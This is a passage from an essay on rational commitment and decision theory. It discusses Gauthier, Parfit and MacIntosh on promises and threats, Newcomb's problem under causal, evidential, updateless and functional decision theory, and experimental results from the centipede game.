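$$r\left[\tfrac{2}{3}p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)\right] + (1-r)\,\tfrac{1}{3}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\left[rp - (1-r)q\right].$$

A straightforward maximiser gains only when he exploits someone, so he can expect

$$r\left[q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-q)\right] + (1-r)\,\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}rq.$$

The constrained maximiser does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which is the same as

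$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{r+1}{r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. The ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth are constrained maximisers, and 2 even if almost everyone is. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.45 in an evenly divided population and straightforward maximisers 0.40. If one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, the averages are about 0.30 and 0.35. At these values of *p* and *q*, constrained maximisers do better only if they make up more than two-sevenths of the population.

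So there is no general proof that cooperation is advantageous, and Gauthier's argument requires that people can fairly easily tell who is disposed to cooperate. The condition also falls short of what he wants from it, because it compares two kinds of people. It doesn't explain why a constrained maximiser who has correctly recognised another should cooperate and get 2/3 when he could defect and get 1.

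### Gauthier in 1984

Gauthier argues that if it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off. He applied this principle to deterrence in 1984. In MacIntosh's reconstruction of the argument, *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), intending to retaliate is rational because it gives the nation its best prospects. Since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, retaliating must be rational too.

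Kavka could accept the last premise and argue in the opposite direction, that retaliating is irrational because it is pointless, and that a rational agent therefore can't intend it. The premise that links intentions to acts doesn't determine whether we should judge the intention or the act first.

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) thought that it might be right to form the intention to retaliate and still wrong to fulfil it. Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculations made sense only if some precommitment guaranteed that the retaliator would carry out her threat. That would make the example much less interesting, because if a machine launched the missiles, nobody would have to justify a decision to retaliate.

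Vorobej raised a more awkward difficulty using Gauthier's own test. A disposition to retaliate is the most useful one to have before an attack, but after an attack the most useful one is a disposition not to retaliate. If acts are rational when they express the most useful disposition, Gauthier has to explain why the old disposition should count and not the new one. He answered that the agent had already taken into account the possibility that the threat would fail, so to reconsider would be to count it twice. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing, and he seems right. The intention to retaliate might have prevented an attack when the agent formed it, but once the attack has happened, the intention can only cause more harm.

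### Gauthier in 1994

By 1994 Gauthier had given up this defence of deterrence. He still thought that an agent could have good reason to do something costly because she had earlier committed herself to it. But he now held that the earlier intention binds her only if, by carrying it out, her life will go at least as well as it would have gone had she never formed it. Otherwise she should do whatever is best now.

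The hitchhiker passes the test because, if he pays, he is still $9,000 better off than he would be in the desert. The toxin drinker also passes, because he has a million dollars and a stomach ache instead of neither. Gauthier answers those who call it mad to drink the toxin by saying that it is mad not to be the sort of person who would.

The condition also covers foolish promises. Suppose you sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, whatever happens, having forgotten that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to either of you, you would have done better to promise nothing, so you may break your word. But suppose you offer $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to you, you are no worse off than if you had offered nothing, so you should pay, even though you could have struck a better bargain. If buyers felt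 free to withdraw whenever they realised they had offered too much, sellers who could tell would refuse to deal with them.

Threats are different. Gauthier imagines two farm owners who share the upkeep of a lane until one decides to leave the work to the other, who threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to each of them and its upkeep costs 6. If they share the work equally, each gets 7. If the threatener does it all, she gets 4 and her neighbour gets 10. If neither does it, both get nothing.

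If the threat works, she keeps her 7 and never has to act on it. If it fails, she can carry it out and get 0, or back down and get 4. She would also have had 4 if she had never made the threat, so carrying it out leaves her worse off than not making it, and under the 1994 condition she should back down. Because she knows this beforehand, she can't sincerely make the threat. The same goes for the nation facing a nuclear attack.

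Gauthier explains the difference by what the agent has learned. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the first farmer's assurance has worked as he hoped. But a threatener whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time, and she would be ignoring this if she carried it out anyway.

This result supports keeping promises but not blowing up the world, which may make it attractive, but it also rules out some promises that both sides would expect to gain from. Gauthier gives an example. A farmer gets 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If they help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and, if he is unlucky, 0 with probability 0.2. Promising to return the help is therefore worth 6.4 to him on average. The neighbour gets 9 by staying at home, 10 if the farmer returns the help, and 0 if he doesn't. A promise to return the help "unless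 I'm unlucky" is worth only 8 to the neighbour, so he will stay at home unless the farmer promises unconditionally. Under the 1994 condition the farmer can't do that, because if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him with 0, and he would have had 5 if he had never given it.

Gauthier's remedy is to let the agent judge a whole policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost it more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the firm has done better with the policy than it would have done without one, it should retaliate. A farmer who often faces such gambles could likewise adopt a policy of keeping his promises even when he is unlucky. The only threats this reasoning cannot justify are those Gauthier calls apocalyptic, because the loss from carrying one out would exceed everything the policy had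 ever gained.

This partly restores what the change of view took away. It also makes the answer depend on how an agent divides up her past. She should carry out a failed threat if it belongs to a successful policy but back down if it stands alone, even if her present choice is the same in both cases.

### The coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit objects to the idea that an act can be rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Two men live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

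Gauthier at first accepted that, because it was rational for the agent to become a threat-ignorer, it is also rational for him to refuse the coconut and die. Later, in a reply to Parfit, Gauthier required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. This requirement seems to avoid the conclusion that refusing is rational, since the disposition is about to kill the agent.

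Parfit changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has then made his life go better on the whole, even if it ends today. A rescue party has also just landed, so giving up a coconut now won't lead to slavery. The revised view still implies that he should refuse. The 1994 test for policies has the same flaw, although Parfit doesn't discuss it. Without the policy, the man would already be dead, so he is no worse off for having adopted it, even if he dies now.

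Gauthier could require the disposition to be useful at the time of acting. That would save the man on the island, but it would also release the farmer from his promise. The farmer's trustworthiness was useful while his neighbour was deciding whether to help, but once the harvest is in, he would do better to lose it just long enough to leave for Florida. Both the farmer and the threat-ignorer have a disposition that has already benefited them and would now make them worse off, so it is difficult to find a rule that binds the farmer without also binding the threat-ignorer.

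Parfit holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He borrows a case from Thomas Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and will soon leave, so the drug was well worth taking. But while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it would be odd to call that rational just because taking the drug was. Parfit regards acts like these as unwelcome side effects, since the man had to be mad, or seem mad, to make the threats useless, but he didn't have to burn his manuscripts.

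Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we believed his theory. Parfit replied that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded us for believing that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, we would have a reason to make ourselves believe it, but no evidence that it was true.

This is a strong reply to the argument that useful dispositions make the acts they lead to rational. It is less clear that it answers Gauthier's complaint that people who follow the ordinary theory, which directs them to pursue their own good, end up stranded in the desert. Parfit doesn't count this as an objection, because people can be worse off for being rational, just as they could be worse off for reasoning well about evidence. Gauthier thinks a way of deliberating exists to serve the agent's aims and should be judged by how well it does so, including by the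 opportunities it opens up. They disagree about what a theory of rationality is for, and more examples are unlikely to settle that. Even Gauthier admits that no theory can guarantee that an agent's choices will look best from every point in her life.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks neither of Gauthier's theories supports even the keeping of promises, because Vorobej's difficulty applies to them too. After the neighbour has helped, the farmer can form a new intention to leave without returning the help. Carrying out this intention would make him better off than never forming it, so it passes the 1994 test. Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent who reverted like this would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, because others would know his commitments were empty. MacIntosh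 agrees but doesn't think Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that rules out such reverting.

He also objects that, when it comes to threats, Gauthier's later theory protects an agent from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to a much likelier one. On the figures above, a nation that can't sincerely threaten has an expected payoff of −40 when it could have had −10. The theory also gives contradictory advice. Suppose the nation's leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge. Under the theory, she should do it because it would improve her prospects, but she should not do it because it would give her a forbidden intention.

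MacIntosh traces the problem to an assumption that Gauthier and his critics share, that the agent's preferences stay fixed. A leader who wants as little harm as possible would best serve that aim by changing her preferences slightly, so that she still wants this unless an attack comes despite her threat, in which case she prefers to retaliate. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate, and if the attack comes, she will be doing what she most wants by retaliating. Lewis and Kavka had considered adding a desire for retaliation, but objected that her other desires would still outweigh it. MacIntosh answers that she must revise her whole ranking of preferences so that retaliation comes first after an attack.

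MacIntosh's proposal changes the payoffs but keeps the ordinary principle that a rational act is the one that best serves the agent's preferences at the time. An ordinary chain store that followed his advice would turn itself into what Kreps and Wilson call a tough store, and nobody disputes that a tough store should fight. The dispute is over whether anyone can change her preferences in this way because the change would benefit her. MacIntosh says that a fully rational person would need no hypnotist or pill, because her desires would adjust as naturally as beliefs adjust to evidence. But evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while an offer of a million dollars has no comparable bearing on whether the toxin is worth drinking. People who have tried and failed to want something because wanting it would be convenient may doubt that their failure was irrational.

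Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, addresses a one-person version of the problem. Suppose that going to a party and having one drink is worth 2 to someone, staying at home is worth 1, and going and drinking all night is worth 0. He knows that after one drink he will want another. If he assumes that he will give in, he stays at home. A resolute chooser goes, has one drink and stops, because that was his plan. His later self sticks to what his earlier self decided, much as the farmer would keep his word to his neighbour. He avoids the hangover without having to arrange for a friend to take him home.

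### When the other party makes a mistake

All these positions look better when everyone correctly predicts what everyone else will do. If a threat always deters, for example, nobody has to carry it out. So it helps to test the positions on cases where an observer predicts wrongly.

Suppose that entrants in the chain store game, again with Selten's payoffs, can read the store's policy without needing a record. The store's policy is to fight anyone who enters. The first nineteen entrants see this and stay out, which earns the store 95, but the twentieth misreads the policy and comes in. The store can now finish with 95 by fighting or 97 by sharing the market. Either total is more than the 40 it would have earned without the policy. If there had been only one town, and the entrant had ignored the store's threat, the store would have got 0 by fighting or 2 by sharing, compared with 2 if it had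 made no threat.

The donor can also make a mistake. Suppose he requires you to intend to drink the toxin whether or not he pays. You form that intention, but he wrongly decides that you are bluffing, and in the morning you find that he has not paid.

| | One town, threat ignored | Town 20, after nineteen successes | Toxin, no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, 1984 | Fight | Fight | Drink |
| Gauthier, 1994 | Share | Fight | Don't drink |
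| Parfit | Share | Share | Don't drink |
| MacIntosh, after the change of preferences | Fight | Fight | Drink |

Drinking the toxin for nothing is the hardest of these to defend. Gauthier's early theory requires you to drink because forming the intention was a good bet, and MacIntosh's requires it because you now prefer to drink. But MacIntosh allows an exception when an agent learns that her commitment could never have influenced the other party. Her new preferences then give her no reason to carry it out. On this view, the store should fight an entrant who understood the threat and gambled, but not one whom no threat could have deterred. In practice, the store may find it very hard to tell which kind of entrant it faces.

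Gauthier's later theory gives the answers about the toxin and the single town that are easiest to accept. But in town 20 it recommends a price war that deters nobody, because the store would still be 55 ahead. Parfit would say that the store keeps the 95 it has already earned whatever it does now, so it might as well take the other 2 by not fighting.

A resolute chooser can be wrong about whether he will keep to his plan, even when nobody else has to predict what he will do. With the payoffs above, the man should go to the party only if he has at least an even chance of stopping after one drink.

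The driver in the desert may also make mistakes in the agent's favour, by stopping for people who wouldn't pay. Suppose she goes by her impression of people, and stops for 53% of those who would pay her and 47% of those who wouldn't. Someone who would pay can expect 0.53 × $9,000 = $4,770, and someone who wouldn't can expect 0.47 × $10,000 = $4,700. So an observer who is only slightly better than a coin toss can make it worthwhile to be a person who pays. But by the time the man is home and deciding whether to pay, the driver has already predicted what he would do. Newcomb's problem raises the question of whether his paying can still matter through that prediction.

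## Can a choice matter through a prediction that has already been made?

Newcomb's problem, like the hitchhiker's, depends on a prediction that has already been made, but it involves no promise or favour. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and has left it empty otherwise.

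### One box or two?

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you take one box, it probably foresaw this, so you can expect

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000.$$

If you take both, you can expect

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

One-boxing has the higher evidential value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

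Causal decision theory recommends the act whose effects you expect to be best. The opaque box is already full or empty, and your choice can't change that. If *p* is the probability that it is full, the expected payoff is $1,000,000*p* for one-boxing and $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Evidential decision theory uses the same payoffs and predictor accuracy, but lets *p* change with the act you are considering.

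The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a common defence of two-boxing, in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would tell you to take both boxes, and you know this without asking her. One-boxers reply that nearly all of them leave as millionaires, while nearly all two-boxers leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave one-boxers a better choice, between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and that they took the smaller sum.

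Evidential decision theory also faces an awkward case, in which a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to advise against smoking because it would be evidence of having the gene, even though abstaining can't remove the gene. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, credits Arif Ahmed and Huw Price with showing that such cases would have to be highly unusual. If the gene works by producing a craving, for example, someone who notices the craving already has that evidence, and smoking adds no more.

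### Predictions still to come

Causal decision theorists accept that conduct can change expectations. If someone watches you take one box today and uses this to predict what you will do tomorrow, your choice today affects what is in tomorrow's boxes, and that effect counts in causal decision theory. The dispute is only about predictions made before you choose.

How sure you are of the order therefore matters. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats the problem as a game in which the answer depends on the probability that the agent gives to the order of moves. With the usual payoffs, causal decision theory favors taking one box if you think there is more than a one in a thousand chance that the predictor will fill the box after seeing your choice. Some people may be drawn to one-boxing because they don't believe that the prediction has already been made.

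Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing while accepting that the prediction comes before the choice. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball is hit. They argue that a rational decision likewise has to fit the person's other states of mind over time, and that this gives the choice and the prediction a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. But a causal decision theorist could accept the common cause and point out that smoking and cancer also have one in the gene example.

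### Ten rounds with different forecasters

Suppose an agent who follows causal decision theory plays ten rounds, with fresh boxes each time. The first forecaster bases its predictions only on her past choices. It fills the opaque box in the first round, and after that it fills the box whenever she took just one box in the previous round.

Taking both boxes gives her an extra $1,000 now and costs her $1 million in the next round. She therefore takes one box in each of the first nine rounds and both in the last, for a total of $10,001,000. If she took both every time, she would get $1,010,000.

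The forecaster's response could be much weaker than this. If taking one box now raises the chance of a full box by *d* in each of *n* later rounds, she should take one box when

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times nd > 1{,}000.$$

With nine rounds to come, a rise of about a hundredth of a percentage point in each would be enough.

An evidential decision theorist would also take both boxes in the last round. She knows her record and how the forecaster uses it, so she already knows that the box is full and learns nothing more from her choice. The forecaster is wrong in that round but right in the other nine. A good record of correct predictions therefore doesn't establish that an agent's present choice is evidence about the present prediction. That also depends on how the forecaster works and what the agent knows about it.

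A different forecaster could reason from her theory, knowing that she follows causal decision theory. Suppose it is also common knowledge between them that round 10 is the last. As in the chain-store game, backward induction then gives the same result in every round. She takes both boxes, and the forecaster, expecting this, leaves the opaque one empty. She gets $1,000 a round, or $10,000 in all.

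The agent has the same theory and the same choices with both forecasters. Her conduct changes expectations only in the first case because the forecasters use different evidence. Even a slight doubt about her theory could change the second result. Taking only the empty box in one round costs her $1,000, which she would recover if doing so raised the chances of a full box by a total of 1/1000 over the later rounds. If the forecaster had such a doubt, she might therefore have a reason to start one-boxing, as an ordinary chain store has a reason to fight.

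A third forecaster could read her rule for all ten rounds before the first one. The best rule to have would then be to take one box every time, which would earn her $10 million. But in any given round she could get another $1,000 by breaking it.

### When the agent adopts the rule

If an agent knows that she will face Newcomb's problem and the predictor hasn't examined her yet, causal decision theory tells her to bind herself to one-boxing if she can. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, treats this as uncontroversial. He adds that such an agent would not later decide to take one box, but would carry out her plan blindly.

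Binding herself to a rule doesn't help an agent with predictions that have already been made. Suppose one predictor examined her on Monday and another will examine her on Friday. Both are right 99% of the time, and both will present their boxes on Saturday. On Wednesday she reviews how she makes decisions and adopts the rule with the best effects, which is to take one box from Friday's predictor and both from Monday's, because nothing she does on Wednesday can affect what happened on Monday. She can expect $990,000 from Friday's problem and $11,000 from Monday's. Someone who would take one box in both problems could expect $990,000 from each.

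This is true even if Monday's predictor foresaw that she would review her rule on Wednesday. Adopting a rule is an act, and an agent who judges that act only by its effects will ignore predictions made before she adopts the rule.

Two theories are meant to avoid this restriction. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. It evaluates complete policies, which give an action for every observation the agent might make, and it uses the probabilities she had before making any of them. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, the agent chooses the output she would like every instance of her decision function to give. A decision function is the procedure that turns a description of her situation into a choice. If the predictor simulated her, the simulation was another instance of that function.

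The difference is clearest when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it expects you to take only that box on seeing the million. You see the million. Causal and evidential decision theory both tell you to take both boxes, since you know what is in them. But predictors will foresee this, so followers of either theory can expect only $11,000 before they see the boxes. Someone whose policy is to take one box on seeing the million, and otherwise to take both, can expect

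$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010.$$

Updateless and functional decision theory recommend this policy, and they recommend following it after the million has come into view.

### Separating the act from the rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories using causal diagrams. Their diagrams have one point for the agent's act and another for the rule behind it, with arrows from causes to effects. In a simplified form, Newcomb's problem looks like this, with the same payoff at both ends:

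$$\text{payoff} \leftarrow \text{prediction} \leftarrow \text{rule} \rightarrow \text{act} \rightarrow \text{payoff}$$

Each theory calculates the expected payoff *E*[*U*] differently. The term "do" means setting something from outside, regardless of its usual causes.

- **Causal decision theory** calculates *E*[*U* | do(act), observations]. Setting the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. Only the arrow from the act to the payoff counts.
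- **Evidential decision theory** calculates *E*[*U* | act, observations]. The act is evidence about the rule, which is evidence about the prediction. The theory reads the arrow from the rule to the act backwards, then follows the arrows from the rule to the prediction and the payoff.
- **Functional decision theory** calculates *E*[*U* | do(rule)]. It sets the rule and follows the arrows forwards in both directions, one way through the act and the other through the prediction.

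When the boxes are transparent, there is also an arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor put in them before she chooses. If she follows evidential decision theory, she takes the contents as known, so her act gives her no further evidence about them. If she follows functional decision theory, she doesn't take the contents as known when comparing rules, so she still counts the arrow from the rule to the prediction.

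The diagrams also clarify the problem of Monday and Friday. The arrow to Monday's prediction starts from the rule the agent had on Monday. When she adopts a rule on Wednesday, she sets a later point in the diagram, and no arrow runs from that point to the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of causal decision theory that sets the original rule instead, as if the agent could choose it before anyone examined her.

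Updateless causal decision theory still disagrees with functional decision theory in some cases. Suppose two programs with identical code play the prisoner's dilemma. Physically changing one program's rule wouldn't change the other's, so updateless causal decision theory recommends defection. Functional decision theory treats both rules as results of the same computation, so if that result were different, both programs would act differently. It therefore recommends cooperation.

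| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent, million visible | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The diagrams also show why some versions of these problems are impossible. Suppose the predictor puts the million in a transparent box whenever it expects the agent to take one box, and she decides to take one box only if the million is missing. Any prediction will be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by having the predictor forecast only her response to a full box. They recommend, as a general principle, that accurate predictions should depend on the agent's rule instead of her act.

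People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues expect such problems to arise more often for AI systems, because others can copy or inspect their code.

### Perfect Prediction Equilibrium

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies one-box reasoning to games. Each player assumes that the others have predicted that player's choice correctly and would have predicted any other choice correctly. In one example, Peter can decline to deal with Mary or do his part of an exchange. If he does his part, Mary can do hers or keep everything.

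| Course of play | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter declines | 0 | 0 |
| Peter does his part, Mary does hers | 1 | 1 |
| Peter does his part, Mary keeps everything | −1 | 2 |

By backward induction, Mary would keep everything, so Peter declines and both get 0. Fourny and colleagues reason from the beginning of the game instead:

1. Suppose everyone knew that Mary was going to keep everything. Peter would decline, to get 0 rather than −1, and she would have no chance to do it. So this can't be the outcome that everyone predicts, and the players rule it out.
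2. Peter now has a choice between 0 and 1, so he does his part.
3. Mary's only remaining option is to do hers. Both get 1.

Mary would get 2 by cheating if Peter's move stayed the same. But she reasons that if she were going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and declined. Fourny and colleagues stress that her reasoning doesn't involve changing the past. Two things can depend on each other, in that one would have been different if the other had been, even though neither causes the other. Fourny and colleagues think two-boxers and one-boxers are both rational but make different assumptions about this dependence.

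In a finite two-player game where each player sees all earlier moves and is never indifferent between outcomes, this method provably leads to exactly one outcome. No other outcome is better for both players.

In the three-move game, the method gives a different result from backward induction. Player 1 would not continue if he foresaw that player 2 would stop, because he would get 1 instead of 2. The players therefore rule out her stopping. He continues, she continues, and he takes, so he gets 4 and she gets 2. She knows that he will take, and she would get 3 by stopping if his first move stayed the same. But if she were going to stop, he would have foreseen it and ended the game at once, leaving her with 0. When only player 2 could read player 1's policy, he did better with a policy of giving. Here he also predicts her, so he doesn't need to give.

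The weak point is the moment after Mary receives Peter's contribution, when an ordinary Mary could keep it and prove him wrong. Fourny and colleagues can reply that this never happens when everyone correctly predicts the outcome, but their theory includes no assumptions about points that play doesn't reach. Peter can't use it to decide what to do if he has some doubt about Mary. If the probability that she will cheat is *e*, his expected payoff from doing his part is 1 − 2*e*, so he should decline if *e* is more than 1/2.

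### Following a policy to a known loss

Schwarz objects to functional decision theory with a story about blackmail. In the story, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because people who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

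In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The left one is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. Her failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. You know all this from a note she left, and there is nobody else in the universe. According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory you should take the left box and burn. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

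Abram Demski replies that we should judge the policy by the probabilities that held before you saw the bomb. A policy of going right costs $100 for certain. A policy of going left costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case you die. On these figures, going left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. Demski also thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in it, and that we should test theories against that whole process.

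MacAskill answers that this standard ignores what people have learned. Suppose you used to expect that you would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by your earlier probabilities, you should choose avocado. Demski has the good reply that the best policy by those same probabilities was to choose whichever you turned out to like, so an updateless agent will choose hummus. Such an agent can use information as well as anyone else. Its choices are unusual only when its response to an observation affects how likely it is to make that observation, or what happens elsewhere.

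The details of the bomb case matter for the same reason. Another reader of MacAskill's critique asks whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, you can have a policy of taking the left-hand box when there is no bomb and the right-hand box when there is one. The predictor will still expect you to go left, and you will survive if she puts a bomb there by mistake, so an updateless agent who sees a bomb should take the right-hand box. The disagreement remains only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

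In that version, Demski's argument shows that going left is a good policy. Critics could accept this, because it doesn't settle whether you should still follow the policy once you know you are the rare person it will kill. Like Parfit, MacAskill holds that a disposition worth having can lead to a mistaken act.

### Do policy-followers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whether we compare agents who face the same choice. Once someone is facing a blackmailer, or can see the contents of both boxes, they do better by following causal decision theory, though people who follow functional decision theory may face better choices in the first place.

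Even over a lifetime, an agent's result depends on which predictors she meets. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon asks what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon puts $1 million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in this new case. People who would two-box in the original problem get $1,001,000, and people who would one-box get $1,000.

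A reader objected that we often meet people who trust us because they have judged our character, but rarely meet anyone like the demon. This is reasonable if the question is which disposition serves people best in the actual world. But the advantage then depends on facts about that world, so it can't show that one theory is correct everywhere. Schwarz also suggests that real people don't care only about money. Under causal decision theory, a prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own should stay silent, and a blackmailer's victim who is proud enough should refuse.

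In another of Schwarz's examples, the policy bears on a decision made before you were born. Having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather have a miserable life than none. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends that you have one. Causal decision theorists in your position stay childless and are happier. In a comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, one reader accepts that agents who do well would have the child. That position is consistent, but it means accepting a lifelong loss to match a decision your father has already made.

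### What counts as modelling the agent?

Functional decision theory needs to distinguish between predictions that depend on the agent's decision function and those that merely correlate with her choice. MacAskill doubts that anyone can do this. Suppose Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. The predictor isn't running anything like your decision function, so functional decision theory apparently implies that you should take both boxes, even though the theory is supposed to explain why one-boxing is right.

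This example is less damaging if you know how the predictor works. If you know that you are Scottish and that the predictor considers only nationality, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. Evidential decision theory then recommends two-boxing too, as it did in the last round with the forecaster that used the record. The objection is stronger if you don't know what the predictor relied on. Demski suggested that functional decision theorists could accept two-boxing in such cases, but MacAskill thinks this would remove much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor makes its prediction.

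He also describes a series of cases, each slightly more complicated than the last, from a simple physical process to a sophisticated predictor. At some point the theory's recommendation would have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference could matter so much.

Even with a simulation, it may be unclear whether two processes are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreign sign marks negative numbers, as ours does, the calculators compute different things, but if it marks positive numbers, they compute the same thing and write it differently. He thinks no further fact settles which interpretation is correct, so whether the predictor ran your decision function depends on how someone chooses to interpret its output.

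Schwarz sees a related problem with supposing that a decision function had given a different output. If the function is a piece of mathematics, this is like supposing that 2 + 2 had been 5. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition would imply both that the opaque box was full and that it was empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz asks why they don't instead have the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, since that supposition involves no mathematical falsehood.

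Demski accepts that these difficulties are real but thinks other theories face them too when the agent is a program that can prove things about its own behaviour. He describes functional decision theory as an umbrella term left partly vague on purpose, and thinks updateless decision theory is clearer for problems with a single agent and no uncertainty about mathematics.

As another way around the problem, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory could usually replace functional decision theory. To apply causal decision theory, researchers could in principle assign acts at random to similar agents and record the results. Functional decision theory requires knowing what would happen if the output of a computation changed everywhere at once, and nobody knows of a similar experiment for that. Updateless evidential decision theory needs only the observed connection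 between agents' rules and what happens to them. An agent who used it wouldn't have to decide whether a predictor had simulated her, but she would have to decide which agents were similar enough to learn from.

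## Do observers in fact revise their expectations?

An observer may have good reason to learn from someone's past choices and still fail to do so. Laboratory experiments can test whether observers learn. Many use the centipede game, because people rarely play it as backward induction predicts.

In the game McKelvey and Palfrey used in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), players take turns to take the larger part of a growing pile of money, which ends the game, or pass. According to EconPort, a website on experimental economics, the first player took the money on the first move in 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of the four-move games with larger sums. Caltech reported in its magazine that only one of the 138 participants took the money at every opportunity, although players became more likely to take it with each turn.

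These results don't show that the players learned anything from each other's moves. McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that each player saw a small chance that the other was an altruist. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early, so that the other will keep passing, and to take more often as the pile grows. But the fallible players in Rosenthal's model behave in much the same way, and their expectations don't depend on past moves. Some of the passing was probably plain generosity or confusion, since nine people passed at the fourth and last move, when passing could only cost them money.

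Inexperience may also have contributed. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the game over ten rounds with changing opponents and found that play moved towards the backward-induction outcome somewhat faster.

### Chess players

Chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead. When Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked players play the centipede game, 69% stopped at the first move, including every Grandmaster. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, followed this design closely with 206 players at two American tournaments, but only 3.9% stopped at the first move, and none of the sixteen Grandmasters who moved first did.

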